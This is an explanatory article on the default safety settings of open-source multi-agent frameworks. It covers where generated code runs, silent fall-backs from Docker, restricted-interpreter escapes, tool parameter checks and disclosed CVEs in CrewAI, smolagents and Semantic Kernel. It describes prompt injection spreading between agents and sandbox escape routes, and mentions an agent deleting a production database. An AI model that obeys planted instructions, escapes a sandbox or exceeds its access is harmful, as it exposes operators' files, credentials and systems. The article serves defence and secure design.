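# Open-source multi-agent frameworks and their default safety settings

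## What agent frameworks do and what their defaults decide

An agent framework is a software library or program that connects a language model to tools and manages the loop in which the model acts. A language model by itself only produces text. The framework finds requests for actions in that text, carries them out on a computer and returns the results to the model for the next round. A multi-agent system has several agents with different roles that exchange messages or hand over tasks. Anyone may read, change and build on the code of an open-source framework.

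Every framework ships with defaults, which determine what the software does when the person setting it up specifies nothing. Maintainers publish the framework, builders write applications on it, and operators run those applications. A default chosen by a maintainer can take effect on an operator's machine without the builder or the operator having looked at it.

### One request, two agents

Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) gives a small example of how to use AutoGen, a framework the company started in 2023. A builder creates two agents, named "assistant" and "user_proxy", then asks for a chart of how Nvidia's and Tesla's share prices have moved since the start of the year. Only the assistant uses a language model. The user proxy stands in for the human user, but AutoGen still counts it as an agent.

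The user proxy passes the request to the assistant. The assistant writes a program to fetch the prices and draw the chart, and sends it back as a message, since it cannot run anything itself. The user proxy extracts the code, runs it, and returns the output. If the output is an error, such as one caused by a missing software package, the assistant reads it and writes a corrected program. The exchange continues until the chart exists or something stops it.

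The builder wrote a handful of lines to get this. Nearly everything else comes from defaults, and at three points they change the outcome.

One default decides where the code runs. It could run directly on the builder's computer, where it can reach whatever the builder's account can reach, including private files and saved passwords, or in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. One kind of sandbox is a Docker container, which gives a program its own file system and view of the network. AutoGen has used a Docker container by default since version 0.2.8. If Docker is not running, AutoGen raises an error and does not run the code. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which would mean running the code without the protection.

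Plenty of agent software has no such boundary. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of the software layers that turn models into agents, found that 31% of the projects in its sample used containers, 45% ran code in a separate process on the same machine, and 17% had no isolation at all. A separate process can keep a crash from taking the agent down, but it can read the same files as the agent unless someone restricts it further.

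The set of available tools is another such point. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command. The model outputs the tool's name and inputs, and the framework runs the function. The share-price example effectively has one tool, running code, which is general enough to replace most others. Other applications give the model narrower functions, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When a builder connects an MCP server, the agent can use the tools on that server.

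*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool call to a system call, the fixed interface through which an ordinary program reaches files and the network, and MCP servers to device drivers that extend the interface. The analogy shows that a check belongs between the model's output and its effect, on every route to that effect. In the paper's experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), the checks sat inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused still succeeded through the shell. A builder who removes the dangerous-looking tools may therefore leave the agent able to do nearly all the same things through the remaining ones.

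Systems also differ in whether an agent must wait for a person to approve an action before taking it. E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for AI-written code, describes a version of the AutoGen chat in which the user presses Enter to run the proposed program. Without that step, the same two agents would run in an unattended loop. Other systems range from requiring no approval, to asking for a one-off confirmation, to using written policies that determine which actions need a person's approval.

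### Prompt injection, and what a second agent adds

Suppose the program in the example downloads a web page of share prices, and somebody has hidden in it an instruction for AI systems to upload the contents of the working folder. The assistant receives the page's text as program output. If the model treats the hidden text as an instruction to follow, this is prompt injection, which occurs when a model takes text in a message, file or web page as an instruction although its user did not give it.

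The weakness is structural because, according to Li and colleagues, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. The model's output then runs with the full permissions of the user's account, unless a sandbox or an approval step restricts it. The settings above limit what happens after a model follows a planted instruction, but none of them stops the model from following it. For example, the upload fails in a container with no network access, and a person who sees the proposed command may refuse it.

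An agent with permission to send files can send them for any reason. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that fixed permissions do not separate an action the developer requested from one that malicious content triggered. The paper treats this as an open problem and calls for an agent's authority to depend on where an instruction came from as well as on a list of permitted actions.

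With several agents, the source of an instruction is harder to see because one agent's output becomes another's input. Microsoft advertises its newer Agent Framework for teams such as a researcher, a writer and a reviewer, or a planner with several executors. If the researcher reads a page containing a planted instruction, that instruction can pass into the researcher's notes, then into a plan, and reach an executor looking like an ordinary internal message. The attack can work even if the agent that read the page has no dangerous tools.

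In experiments on command-line coding agents, Li and colleagues found that sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job, inherit the main agent's permissions. A helper started only to summarise a document could therefore have the same shell access as the main agent. They did not test the programming libraries described below, so inheritance in those libraries still needs to be checked. In AutoGen's example, by contrast, the builder sets code execution separately for each agent that runs code, and the assistant has none.

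### Libraries and ready-made programs

Agent frameworks are either libraries or ready-made programs, and their defaults affect people differently in each case. AutoGen, AG2, CrewAI, LangGraph, smolagents, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and the OpenAI Agents SDK are libraries. A programmer imports them and writes an application around them, so at least one person with some technical knowledge can review the maintainer's choices before the system runs. OpenClaw, OpenHands and Goose are ready-made programs. OpenClaw is a personal assistant, while OpenHands and Goose mainly do software work. The operator installs one, connects it to a model and starts giving it tasks, very often without changing the defaults.

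How widely people use each framework is hard to establish. GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, counts stars, which are closer to bookmarks, but not the people who run a program. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 frameworks and concluded that stars are misleading. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, gained 111,967 stars in a single month but has fewer than 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars, against 41 for LangChain. The paper's preferred measure is the number of code contributors, excluding automated accounts, and the table uses its figures for the libraries. OpenClaw is not in the paper's sample, so its row relies on Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, and on the project's own page, which lists a non-profit foundation as the developer.

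| Framework | Publisher | Code first appeared | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Microsoft | August 2023 | 869 (10 March 2026) |
| LangGraph | LangChain | August 2023 | 607 (10 March 2026) |
| CrewAI | CrewAI Inc. | October 2023 | 645 (10 March 2026) |
| smolagents | Hugging Face | December 2024 | 395 (10 March 2026) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenAI | March 2025 | 438 (10 March 2026) |
| Google ADK | Google | April 2025 | 621 (10 March 2026) |
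| Microsoft Agent Framework | Microsoft | April 2025 | 204 (10 March 2026) |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | November 2025 | about 600 (15 February 2026) |

Zhang and colleagues' sample also leaves out AG2, OpenHands and Goose. AG2 is a separate project that grew out of AutoGen's code, and programmers still import it under the name "autogen".

Contributor counts are also flawed, because they accumulate over a project's whole life. AutoGen tops the table, yet according to its project page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the framework is now in maintenance mode and will get no new features. New users are advised to start with Microsoft Agent Framework, which ranks last among the libraries. Stars have the same problem. Star History's *microsoft/autogen* (2026) lists 57,800 stars for AutoGen on 10 May 2026, with no code updates that week. That is about twice the 28,400 that Star History's *langchain-ai/langgraph*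 (2026) gave LangGraph in early April. Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) counted 372,800 for OpenClaw on 19 May, when the project was about six months old. These numbers show where attention has gone, but they are poor evidence of how many systems run on a given set of defaults.

Developers also combine frameworks. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) examined 1,575 agent-related code repositories and found multi-agent frameworks used with general orchestration libraries, commonly AutoGen with LangChain. An application that combines two frameworks has two sets of defaults, and the maintainers of each may not have planned for the other.

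### Open, closed, partial and tiered defaults

A system's default stance is whether it starts by allowing actions or by refusing them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and sorted their default stances into four kinds.

- Open: the system allows everything until the user locks it down. Aider, a coding assistant for the terminal, has no sandbox.
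- Closed: the system refuses actions until the user configures it to allow them. Their example is OpenAI's Codex, which starts with network access off and can write only inside the project's workspace.
- Partial: common actions go ahead and dangerous ones wait. Cursor, a code editor, edits files automatically but asks before it runs shell commands.
- Tiered: different layers start from different positions. Wang and colleagues place OpenClaw here, because its agent layer denies by default while tools inside the sandbox stay available. (OpenClaw's settings need more room than one label, and have their own section.)

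The terms "open" and "closed" are useful but loose. "Closed" is relative, since by the paper's own account Codex automatically approves operations inside its sandbox and asks only when one would cross the boundary. Some of the examples of open defaults are not strictly defaults. The paper lists GitHub's Copilot CLI as closed because of its directory-by-directory trust, and also as open because of its "YOLO" mode, which skips every approval but has to be chosen by someone.

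Wang and colleagues' broader claim, that open defaults are the source of every public incident in their collection, deserves some caution. The one incident they name is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. They trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The agent clearly had too much access, but they don't establish whether that access came from a default or from a setting someone chose.

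For a library, it makes more sense to label each decision as open or restrictive than to label the whole framework, because its defaults can differ. In AutoGen 0.2.8, the default for whether to run code is open, since execution is on unless the builder turns it off, but the default for where to run it is much more restrictive.

### Where a default is written down

A framework's default for a decision can be set in several places, so the assumption above that someone could look up a single default does not always hold.

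A function's signature, the line of code that lists its options and their default values, looks like the most authoritative source for a default. AG2's reference page *execute code* lists True as the default for "use_docker", so code runs in a container. If the option is set to False, the code runs in the current environment.

Most people start using a framework by copying its quickstart example. The main example in Microsoft's 2024 announcement doesn't set the Docker option, so anyone who copies it gets the default, which runs code in a container. A second snippet further down the page sets the option to False, which turns the container off, and AG2's *Code execution in docker* (2024) includes the same opt-out. Newcomers whose first attempt failed because Docker wasn't running have an obvious reason to copy the second snippet, and if they then write a tutorial, it will pass the opt-out on.

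AutoGen also had a design in which the builder picks an "executor" by name. According to Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executor*, the local executor runs all commands on the host machine and the Docker executor runs them in a container. This design has no option whose default value can be inspected, so the executor named in the example is in practice the default.

Installation choices also affect whether agents can run code in a Docker container. For a development version of AutoGen 0.4, Microsoft's *autogen ext.code executors.docker* lists an optional add-on that the Docker executor requires. A builder who installs the package without the add-on probably doesn't think of that as a security decision.

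Finally, environment variables, which are set on the machine rather than in the program, can override defaults. Setting AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER to False turns off the container for all code-running agents. Suppose a team copies the main example and reviews it. The code doesn't set the Docker option and the documented default is a container, so the team concludes that the code will run in one. But if one member earlier set the variable to False to get through a tutorial, the code will run directly on that member's laptop, and the shared repository will contain no sign of the change.

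## Choosing where generated code runs

Where an agent's code runs limits how much damage bad code can do. A builder can give the agent no way to run code, or can run its code as an ordinary process on the host machine, inside a restricted Python interpreter, in a container on the same machine, or on a separate virtual machine, usually rented from a sandbox company. The four options that run code are listed in order of increasing isolation and setup work, but even a rented machine leaves some things exposed.

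### What each option stops and what it costs

Builders can avoid the risk of harmful generated code by not letting agents run code at all. In AutoGen, they do this by setting "code_execution_config" to False for each agent. The agent's other tools still run with the application's permissions, so it can still do harm through them. Disabling code execution also makes the agent less useful. In Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for the smolagents library, the maintainers argue that models act better through code than through the usual structured tool calls, because a program can nest calls, store results and reuse functions. They built the library around that view. According to Hugging Face's *Agents*, the default agent type writes every tool call as Python, so a builder who wants no generated code has to choose the type that writes its calls as structured data.

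Running code as a host process needs no extra software. AG2's *Code Execution*, in the version for its older "autogen" package, describes a local executor that writes the model's program to a file, runs it in a new process and returns whatever it prints. A time limit, ten seconds in AG2's example, stops a program that never ends. Otherwise, the program can do anything the user's account can do. The new process also normally inherits its parent's environment variables, where many applications keep their model API key. AG2 recommends local execution for development and testing and advises against it in production.

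Working folders and virtual environments, both common in Python, provide very little protection from generated code. A program starts in its working folder but can open files elsewhere. A virtual environment keeps one project's packages separate from another's, and AG2 rates it as package isolation only.

A restricted interpreter runs the model's program but allows only approved operations. smolagents uses one, LocalPythonExecutor, by default. It catches many careless mistakes by blocking shell commands and imports the builder hasn't authorised, and by stopping a loop after a million iterations. But the interpreter runs inside the application with no further isolation, so a program that gets around its rules has the same access as the application. Many ordinary programs also fail because they need a library that isn't authorised. The builder can authorise more imports, but *Autonomous AI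 Agents*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, warns that doing so can lead to serious vulnerabilities.

A container still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and how much it protects the host depends on what the builder connects to it. Builders usually connect a mounted folder, which is a folder on the host that the program inside the container can read and often change. In December 2024, Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* gave the current folder as the default working folder of AutoGen's Docker executor, which mounted it into the container. A developer who started the application from a project folder therefore exposed that project, and any passwords saved in it, to the generated code. Later documentation, on a site hosted by Mintlify, describes a temporary folder as the default instead, which is an improvement.

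Network access varies just as much. AG2's *Code Execution*, in the edition for its newer "ag2" package, lists a Docker environment that starts with no network and 512 MB of memory. It runs as the image's default user, although AG2 recommends a less privileged user if the image has one. Mintlify's list of settings for AutoGen's Docker executor has no option to disable the network. The page recommends disabling it for untrusted code, but its example starts a separate container through Docker's own library, so copying the example doesn't change the container AutoGen uses. A machine-generated code analysis from Open Agent AI Security (2026) claims that AutoGen's containers run as the administrator, with outbound network access and no memory limit. That claim fits the list of settings but needs checking against the installed release.

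Builders themselves put credentials into containers. AG2's Docker example for the older package, for instance, shows how to pass in a token as an environment variable, which any program in that container can then read. Docker is free for this use, but someone has to install it and keep it running. On Linux, Mintlify's fix for a "permission denied" error is to add the user to the "docker" group, which gives that user roughly administrator-level control of the machine. Docker's security page warns that a container's default privileges and mounts may not isolate it completely. E2B (2023), which sells an alternative and so has a reason to emphasize the risk, quotes this warning in a post about AutoGen.

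A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program inside it has far fewer ways to break out to the host. If a sandbox company owns the machine, a program that escapes reaches the company's hardware, not the builder's. AG2 supports four hosted services, including boxd, which gives each sandbox a full Linux virtual machine that starts in about a second. AG2 can also use the sandboxes that some model providers run. These take one line to set up, but the builder can't preinstall packages or keep files between calls.

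Remote sandboxes protect the builder's machine better than they protect the data sent to them. E2B's *AsyncSandbox* lists internet access among the sandbox's features, so a program that receives a confidential spreadsheet could upload it somewhere. The builder also needs an account and a key, pays for use, and must accept another company holding the data. Some services also restrict the software. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* lists the libraries available in Google's managed sandbox, where users cannot install their own.

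### Several agents in one sandbox

Sandboxing gets harder when agents call each other. The simple remote setup in smolagents keeps the model calls on the builder's machine and sends only the generated code to E2B. If that code calls another agent, the second agent needs a model too, but smolagents does not copy the model credentials into the sandbox. In the tutorial for version 1.13.0, Hugging Face therefore advises running the entire multi-agent application inside the sandbox, and its example passes the access token into the sandbox as well.

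Running the agents in the same sandbox as the generated code protects the host but puts an access token within the code's reach. The network also can't be cut off completely, since the agents have to reach their model. Hugging Face's Docker example caps memory at 512 MB, limits the number of processes and drops the container's special privileges, but none of this stops a program from reading the token and sending it out. Builders who use this setup should choose a token that is easy to revoke and can do very little besides call the model.

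Agents can also affect each other through files. In AG2's newer package, agents that share one sandbox tool share its file system, and files persist between calls. If an agent that reads web pages saves a file containing planted instructions, another agent may open it later. CrewAI's E2B tools, by default, use a new sandbox for every tool call and close it afterward, unless the builder asks for a persistent one. This is slower, and inconvenient when one step needs the previous step's files, but it leaves far fewer files for other agents to open.

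### AutoGen's change of default

Before version 0.2.8, released in January 2024, AutoGen had the most exposed combination of defaults. Code execution was on, and the code ran wherever AutoGen was running, which for most newcomers meant their own computer. Microsoft acknowledged in the announcement that new users could easily overlook the risk.

Version 0.2.8 left code execution on but moved it into a Docker container, which AutoGen shuts down after each run. Microsoft labelled this a breaking change, meaning existing applications could stop working after the upgrade. Developers who had been running code locally without choosing to would find out, because either their code would now run in Docker or the program would stop.

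If AutoGen is already running in a container, it executes the code there instead of starting another. The container still protects the host, but it does not isolate the generated code from the application, whose files and keys are in the same container.

Microsoft deliberately left builders the opt-outs described earlier. It accepted that not everyone trying AutoGen for the first time would care about isolation, but it wanted people to know that code would run locally before it did. An error message serves that aim well, because a person has to act before local execution begins. It protects the application's later operators less well, because one person can opt out for all of them.

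AutoGen's redesigned versions (0.4 onwards) use the named executors described earlier. Besides the local and Docker executors, another keeps a Jupyter session open inside a container, so variables survive from one piece of code to the next. Choosing the Docker executor by name keeps the strict behaviour. According to Mintlify's troubleshooting notes, it gives a connection error if Docker has stopped.

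AutoGen's helper function for choosing an executor behaves differently. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors*, in a copy from January 2026, the function uses the Docker executor if it finds a working Docker service. Otherwise it issues a warning and returns the local executor, which runs generated code on the host without isolation. It does the same if Docker is running but the executor fails to initialise, or if the builder never installed the optional Docker package mentioned in the previous section.

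This affects only applications that call the helper, directly or through a component. But two years after Microsoft made a missing container an error, a function in the same project treated it as a warning.

### CrewAI's silent fall-back

CrewAI had a more cautious default than AutoGen on whether agents could run code at all. To let an agent run code, a builder had to add the Code Interpreter Tool or set "allow_code_execution" to True, which, according to CrewAI's documentation, added the tool automatically. The tool ran Python in a Docker container. If it couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in SandboxPython, a restricted Python environment outside the container, and continued with the task.

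Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported the problem, and the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it in March 2026 as note VU#221883. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) lists two CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, that concern the fall-back. (Two more concern the files and web addresses that CrewAI's tools could reach.)

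CVE-2026-2275 concerns a gap in SandboxPython's blocklist of forbidden modules. The list omitted "ctypes", a standard module that lets Python call compiled C functions directly, and code that can make such calls can bypass the sandbox's restrictions on Python. CVE-2026-2287 concerns the switch away from Docker. According to CERT/CC, CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running, and fell back to a setting that an attacker could exploit. CrewAI's maintainers responded that the tool checked for Docker before every execution. If they are right, the problem was the fallback rather than the check.

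In their first response, the maintainers accepted the gap in the blocklist but defended the fall-back as documented behaviour, adding that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. This isn't a strong defence, because documentation helps a builder who reads it while writing the application, and the fall-back happened later, possibly on someone else's machine, when nobody had a reason to read the documentation. The maintainers did concede in the same response that users might expect Docker isolation throughout, and that a silent fall-back could leave code less isolated than expected.

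CrewAI said it was considering clearer warnings and an option to fail closed. The option would presumably have left the fall-back in place for everyone who didn't set it. CrewAI later removed the tool, the container and the fall-back, and listed the removal in the notes for release 1.14.0a4. In its statement in the revised CERT/CC note of May 2026, it directs users to external sandboxes such as E2B and Daytona.

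Removing the tool ends the ambiguity for new installations, but applications that stay on an older release keep the old behaviour. Builders now have to choose a sandbox, pay for it if it's hosted, and set its limits. Below its deprecation notice, CrewAI's *CodeInterpreterTool* still describes the container as "ensuring safety regardless of its content", although no container can guarantee that.

### The same task with Docker stopped

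Suppose an agent has to read a supplier's web page and add up the prices. The builder tested it successfully with Docker running, but the machine has since restarted and Docker is no longer running.

Under AutoGen 0.2.8, the assistant writes a short program and the user proxy tries to run it in a container. There is no Docker service, so AutoGen raises an error, the program never runs, and the operator gets no total. AutoGen has failed closed. The operator loses some time, and in an unattended system the error might cause an outage until somebody notices.

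Under CrewAI's old design, the tool detects that Docker is missing and runs the program in SandboxPython instead. The arithmetic uses nothing on the blocklist, so the operator gets the right total. The tool has partially failed open, because it has replaced a stronger protection with a weaker one. The operator sees the same answer as last month and has no reason to investigate.

If someone has hidden an instruction in the supplier's page and the model follows it by writing a harmful program, AutoGen still doesn't run the program, but CrewAI runs it in an environment with a known hole. If the program gets through that hole, it has the permissions of the account that runs the application. The attacker didn't have to stop Docker, because a routine restart had already triggered the fall-back to the weaker environment.

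AutoGen's later helper function is less safe than either if Docker is missing when the application starts, because it falls back to the local executor. That executor doesn't restrict Python, so the harmful program would not need to exploit a vulnerability. The helper issues a warning, which a developer watching the terminal would probably see, but on a server it goes into a log and the agent continues.

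Failing open can be the right choice when failing closed is more dangerous. A hospital door, for example, may unlock when the power fails so that people aren't trapped. Stopping a program that adds up prices poses no obvious comparable danger. If continuity matters, a builder can name a second sandbox of similar strength as the backup and let the task stop if neither is available.

A weakness of failing closed is that an operator who tires of the Docker error may set the opt-out and leave it there. The code then runs locally every time, even when Docker is running. A reviewer can at least look for the opt-out, whereas a fallback that depends on the machine's state at a given moment won't show up in a code review.

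### Why restricted interpreters keep failing

CrewAI's blocklist was missing an entry, but a better list would probably not have been enough. The smolagents project took the stricter approach and still had repeated escapes.

LocalPythonExecutor breaks the model's program into a tree of elementary operations and carries them out one at a time, instead of passing the program to the normal Python interpreter. It raises an error at any operation it doesn't define. The program can import only modules on an allowlist, which by default has eleven harmless-looking entries, such as the modules for mathematics, dates and random numbers.

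A restricted Python interpreter is hard to secure because Python's parts are connected. The random-number module, for example, holds a reference to the module that can run system commands. Hugging Face gives this example, and its interpreter blocks that route. Python objects also have special attributes, whose names begin and end with double underscores, that expose the language's inner workings. Developers of a restricted interpreter have to find every path from a permitted object to a forbidden one, including paths through libraries that a builder authorises later, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. A container avoids most of this problem because the operating system refuses access to a file regardless of how the Python code came to request it.

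Three escapes from the smolagents executor were published in eight months, each through a different gap in the same set of rules. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, recorded an escape through permitted modules and functions in version 1.14.0, which version 1.17.0 fixed. In September, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) recorded an escape through double-underscore attributes. Hugging Face blocked calls of that kind in version 1.21.0 but told users that the executor was still "not fully isolated". In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described the fix for the September flaw as incomplete in a development version of 1.25.0.

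This count partly reflects how hard people are looking, and a popular library attracts researchers. The severity ratings also differ, with the first two entries scoring 7.6 out of 10 and the third 5.3. But the maintainers now largely agree with their critics. An early, undated edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* described the interpreter as designed for security but not completely secure. By version 1.13.0, the maintainers had written that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. The current reference, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, states, "It is not a security sandbox".

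Their tutorial is less convincing on how likely an attack is. It says the targeted attacks it describes would require a compromised model, which is unlikely with a well-known model from a reputable provider. But an uncompromised model can also produce harmful code after reading a malicious web page. The same tutorial lists this kind of prompt injection as a risk, and the entry for CVE-2025-9959 names prompt injection as the means of attack.

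Even a perfect interpreter would allow some harm through the operations it permits. Hugging Face gives the example of a program that fills the disk with thousands of images, using an image library that the builder authorised for good reasons. Storage limits must be set outside the interpreter.

Running generated code in a remote sandbox is the right response to these risks, but the results it sends back can also be dangerous. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026) records a flaw of the highest severity in smolagents' remote executor, which unsafely converted returned data into Python objects. Data in Python's "pickle" format can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so code in the sandbox could use a pickle to attack the machine the sandbox was meant to protect. According to its current reference, smolagents disables pickle by default and accepts only JSON, a plain data format. Developers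 who re-enable pickle for convenience expose their machines to this attack again.

### Current defaults

The table shows where each framework runs generated code when the builder doesn't specify a location. AutoGen has two rows because both of its designs are still in use.

| Framework | Default location of generated code | If the sandbox is missing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2 | Docker container, with code execution on | Error | Microsoft, version 0.2.8, January 2024 |
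| AutoGen, later design | None for the builder who names an executor; the helper prefers Docker | Error with the Docker executor; local execution with a warning from the helper | Microsoft, source code, January 2026 |
| AG2 | None; the builder must supply an environment | No built-in alternative to fall back to | AG2, version 1.0 and later, undated |
| CrewAI | None; the built-in tool is gone | Depends on the external sandbox | CrewAI's *Code Interpreter*, version 1.15.11, 2026 |
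| smolagents | Restricted interpreter inside the application | Does not apply, since the default uses no sandbox | Hugging Face, version 1.26.0, 2026 |
| LangChain / LangGraph | Not established | Not established | Check the installed release |
| Google ADK | Not established | Not established | Check the installed release |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Not established | Not established | Check the installed release |
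| Microsoft Agent Framework | Not established | Not established | Check the installed release |

A framework can support sandboxes without using one by default. *Best code execution sandbox for OpenAI Agents SDK*, published by the sandbox vendor Modal, dates native sandbox support in OpenAI's library to April 2026 and counts seven hosted providers, along with clients for Docker and the local Unix machine. The local client shows that "sandbox support" can include running code on one's own computer. This list of options doesn't establish where code runs if the builder chooses none of them. Similarly, Google's *Introducing Code Execution* presents a managed sandbox that builders can add to ADK as a tool.

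AG2's new package has the most defensible default of the established frameworks. Its sandbox tool doesn't work until the builder passes it an environment, so forgetting an option can't cause code to run on the host. None of the five environments it ships runs code directly on the host, although a builder can write one that does. The drawback is that builders have one more decision to make before running their first program. The usual choice will probably be whichever environment people copy from the documentation, but all the ones there are sandboxes.

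### The case for running code locally

Local execution is popular for good reasons. A newcomer can install smolagents and have an agent working in minutes, without Docker, an account or a bill. The agent can use files and software already on the machine, and no sandbox company receives the data. Several smolagents agents can also work together without the user having to move credentials into a sandbox. If a maintainer requires a container, some newcomers will give up at the first error message, and others may learn to look for the opt-out.

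The risk depends mostly on what the agent reads. If its only input is the user's own request, a harmful program would have to come from a mistake by the model or from a compromised model, and a person who reads each program before it runs has a fair chance of catching a mistake. Local execution is reasonable under those conditions, particularly from an account that holds nothing valuable. Once the agent, or another agent in the same system, reads web pages, incoming mail or messages from strangers, other people can influence the programs it writes. A container without network access then seems to me the minimum safeguard, and it is even more important when the agent runs unattended.

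Local execution is a problematic default because it stays in place after the conditions that justified it change. A developer tries something out with harmless inputs, the experiment becomes an application, and someone adds web search. Nothing about adding web search prompts anyone to reconsider where the code runs.

Strict defaults give users a reason to loosen them. In AG2's Docker environment, the share-price program described earlier would fail because it has to download prices and the container has no network access. The quick fix is to change the network setting to "bridge", which gives the generated code general access to outside networks. NCC Group instead recommends reserving generated Python for logic, arithmetic and text, and writing specific, constrained tools for anything that accesses the internet or a database. A tool outside the container would fetch the prices and pass them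 to the program, which could then draw the chart without a network connection.

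## Deciding which tools and data the agents can reach

Most of an agent's tools, like the one that fetches share prices, run inside the application and have access to its files, network and passwords. The sandbox does not limit these tools, so their limits depend on the maintainer's default settings and how the builder sets them up.

### How a tool reaches the model

A builder makes a tool available by registering it, which usually means adding a function to the agent's list of tools. The framework sends the model a description of the function but not its code. In an older copy of the source code of LangChain, a general-purpose library from the company that also publishes LangGraph, the file-reading tool is named "read_file" and has the description "Read file from disk" and one parameter, "file_path". To read a file, the model only has to supply the tool's name and a path.

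The builder therefore picks the function, and the model picks the values passed to it. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may be able to choose a file path this way without touching the builder's code. Microsoft advises developers to treat any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. By that standard, a tool that accepts any path exposes every file the application's account can open, while a tool that reads one report named by the builder exposes only that report.

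### Empty tool lists, broad tools

CrewAI agents have no tools by default, and the researcher in CrewAI's own template has only web search.

The tools have their own defaults, though, and for a long time these were much broader. According to earlier CrewAI documentation, the file reader could read any file whose path the agent knew or learned, unless the builder gave it a specific path. The file writer could write anywhere the application had permission to. LangChain's older file tools left the root folder option empty by default, so a builder who wanted to confine the agent to one folder had to know the option existed. Although agents start with no tools, a builder who added a file tool to read one report could expose the whole disk.

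Frameworks also add some tools that the builder did not register. Letting a CrewAI agent delegate work gives it two more tools. According to *CrewAI Memory*, a review of the library's code, switching on a crew's memory adds a tool for searching it and usually another for saving to it. Deep Agents, a package that LangChain builds on LangGraph, adds a helper agent. The model can therefore receive more tools than the builder's code lists, so it is worth printing the list the model receives before an application goes live.

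### Two mistakes in Semantic Kernel

In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. Both could let an attacker use prompt injection to take control of the machine running the agent, even if the builder had not added a tool that looked dangerous.

Microsoft demonstrated CVE-2026-26030, a vulnerability in a Semantic Kernel search feature, with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search function with "Paris" as the city, and the function filters its records by that city before ranking them. By default, Semantic Kernel built this filter by inserting the model's value into a line of Python and evaluating the line, so any Python code in the value also ran on the host.

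The developers had anticipated the danger, so they checked each line for names on a blocklist and ran whatever passed with Python's built-in functions removed. But the blocklist missed several important names, and removing the built-ins achieved little, for the same reason that the smolagents interpreter kept failing. The flaw affected the Python package before version 1.39.4, in agents whose search plugin used the in-memory store with its default filter. The fixed version accepts only approved function calls and approved kinds of expression, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and keeps a blocklist as an extra layer. Builders who write their own search tools can avoid the problem by comparing the city as plain data, which doesn't require evaluating any code.

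The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in a Semantic Kernel plugin that runs generated code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host move files in and out of the sandbox. In the .NET edition, the download helper was accidentally labeled as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file from the sandbox, and nothing checked the location. Code meant to stay in the sandbox could therefore be saved somewhere on the host where it would later run.

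Version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition removed the label, so only the builder's own code can call the function. It also added a check that the destination is in a permitted folder. In both the Python and .NET editions, the upload helper accepted any local path, so it could copy private files into the sandbox. Microsoft describes its protection for uploads as opt-in, so upgrading alone may not protect an application that uploads files.

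Printing the tool list would have exposed the second mistake, because the list would have included an unexpected download function. It wouldn't have exposed the first, because the description of the hotel search was accurate and only someone who read the framework's code would have learned how the filter worked. Builders can't review every line of a framework, so they have good reason to keep even harmless-looking tools in a process that holds few secrets.

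### CrewAI's missing checks

Some of CrewAI's file and web tools didn't check their parameters at all, which led to two of the four flaws in CERT/CC's note on CrewAI. In CVE-2026-2285, the tool for loading JSON files read any path it was given. In CVE-2026-2286, the tools for searching documents fetched any web address they were given. The second flaw is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to request an address that the outsider can't reach, such as a company's internal site or the metadata service that gives a rented cloud machine its credentials.

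CrewAI added protections against both in version 1.14.0. Its vendor statement, which CERT/CC published in May 2026, describes one central function for checking paths and another for checking addresses, which more than 20 tools now use. Centralising the checks is an improvement because a correction to either function reaches every tool that calls it.

The new default for file access is sensible. According to CrewAI's *File Read*, any path the model supplies must lie inside a base folder, which is the application's working folder unless the builder names another. The tool follows shortcuts and parent-folder references to their real location before checking the path. A file the builder names in the code is always allowed, even outside the base folder, but naming it doesn't expose the files next to it. CrewAI's *FileWriterTool* describes similar limits for writing. The writing tool also refuses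 to replace an existing file by default, but the agent supplies that setting at run time, so it guards against accidents but does very little against a planted instruction.

The working folder still often contains more files than the agent needs, as it did for AutoGen's Docker executor. A builder can point the tools at a folder that holds only the necessary documents.

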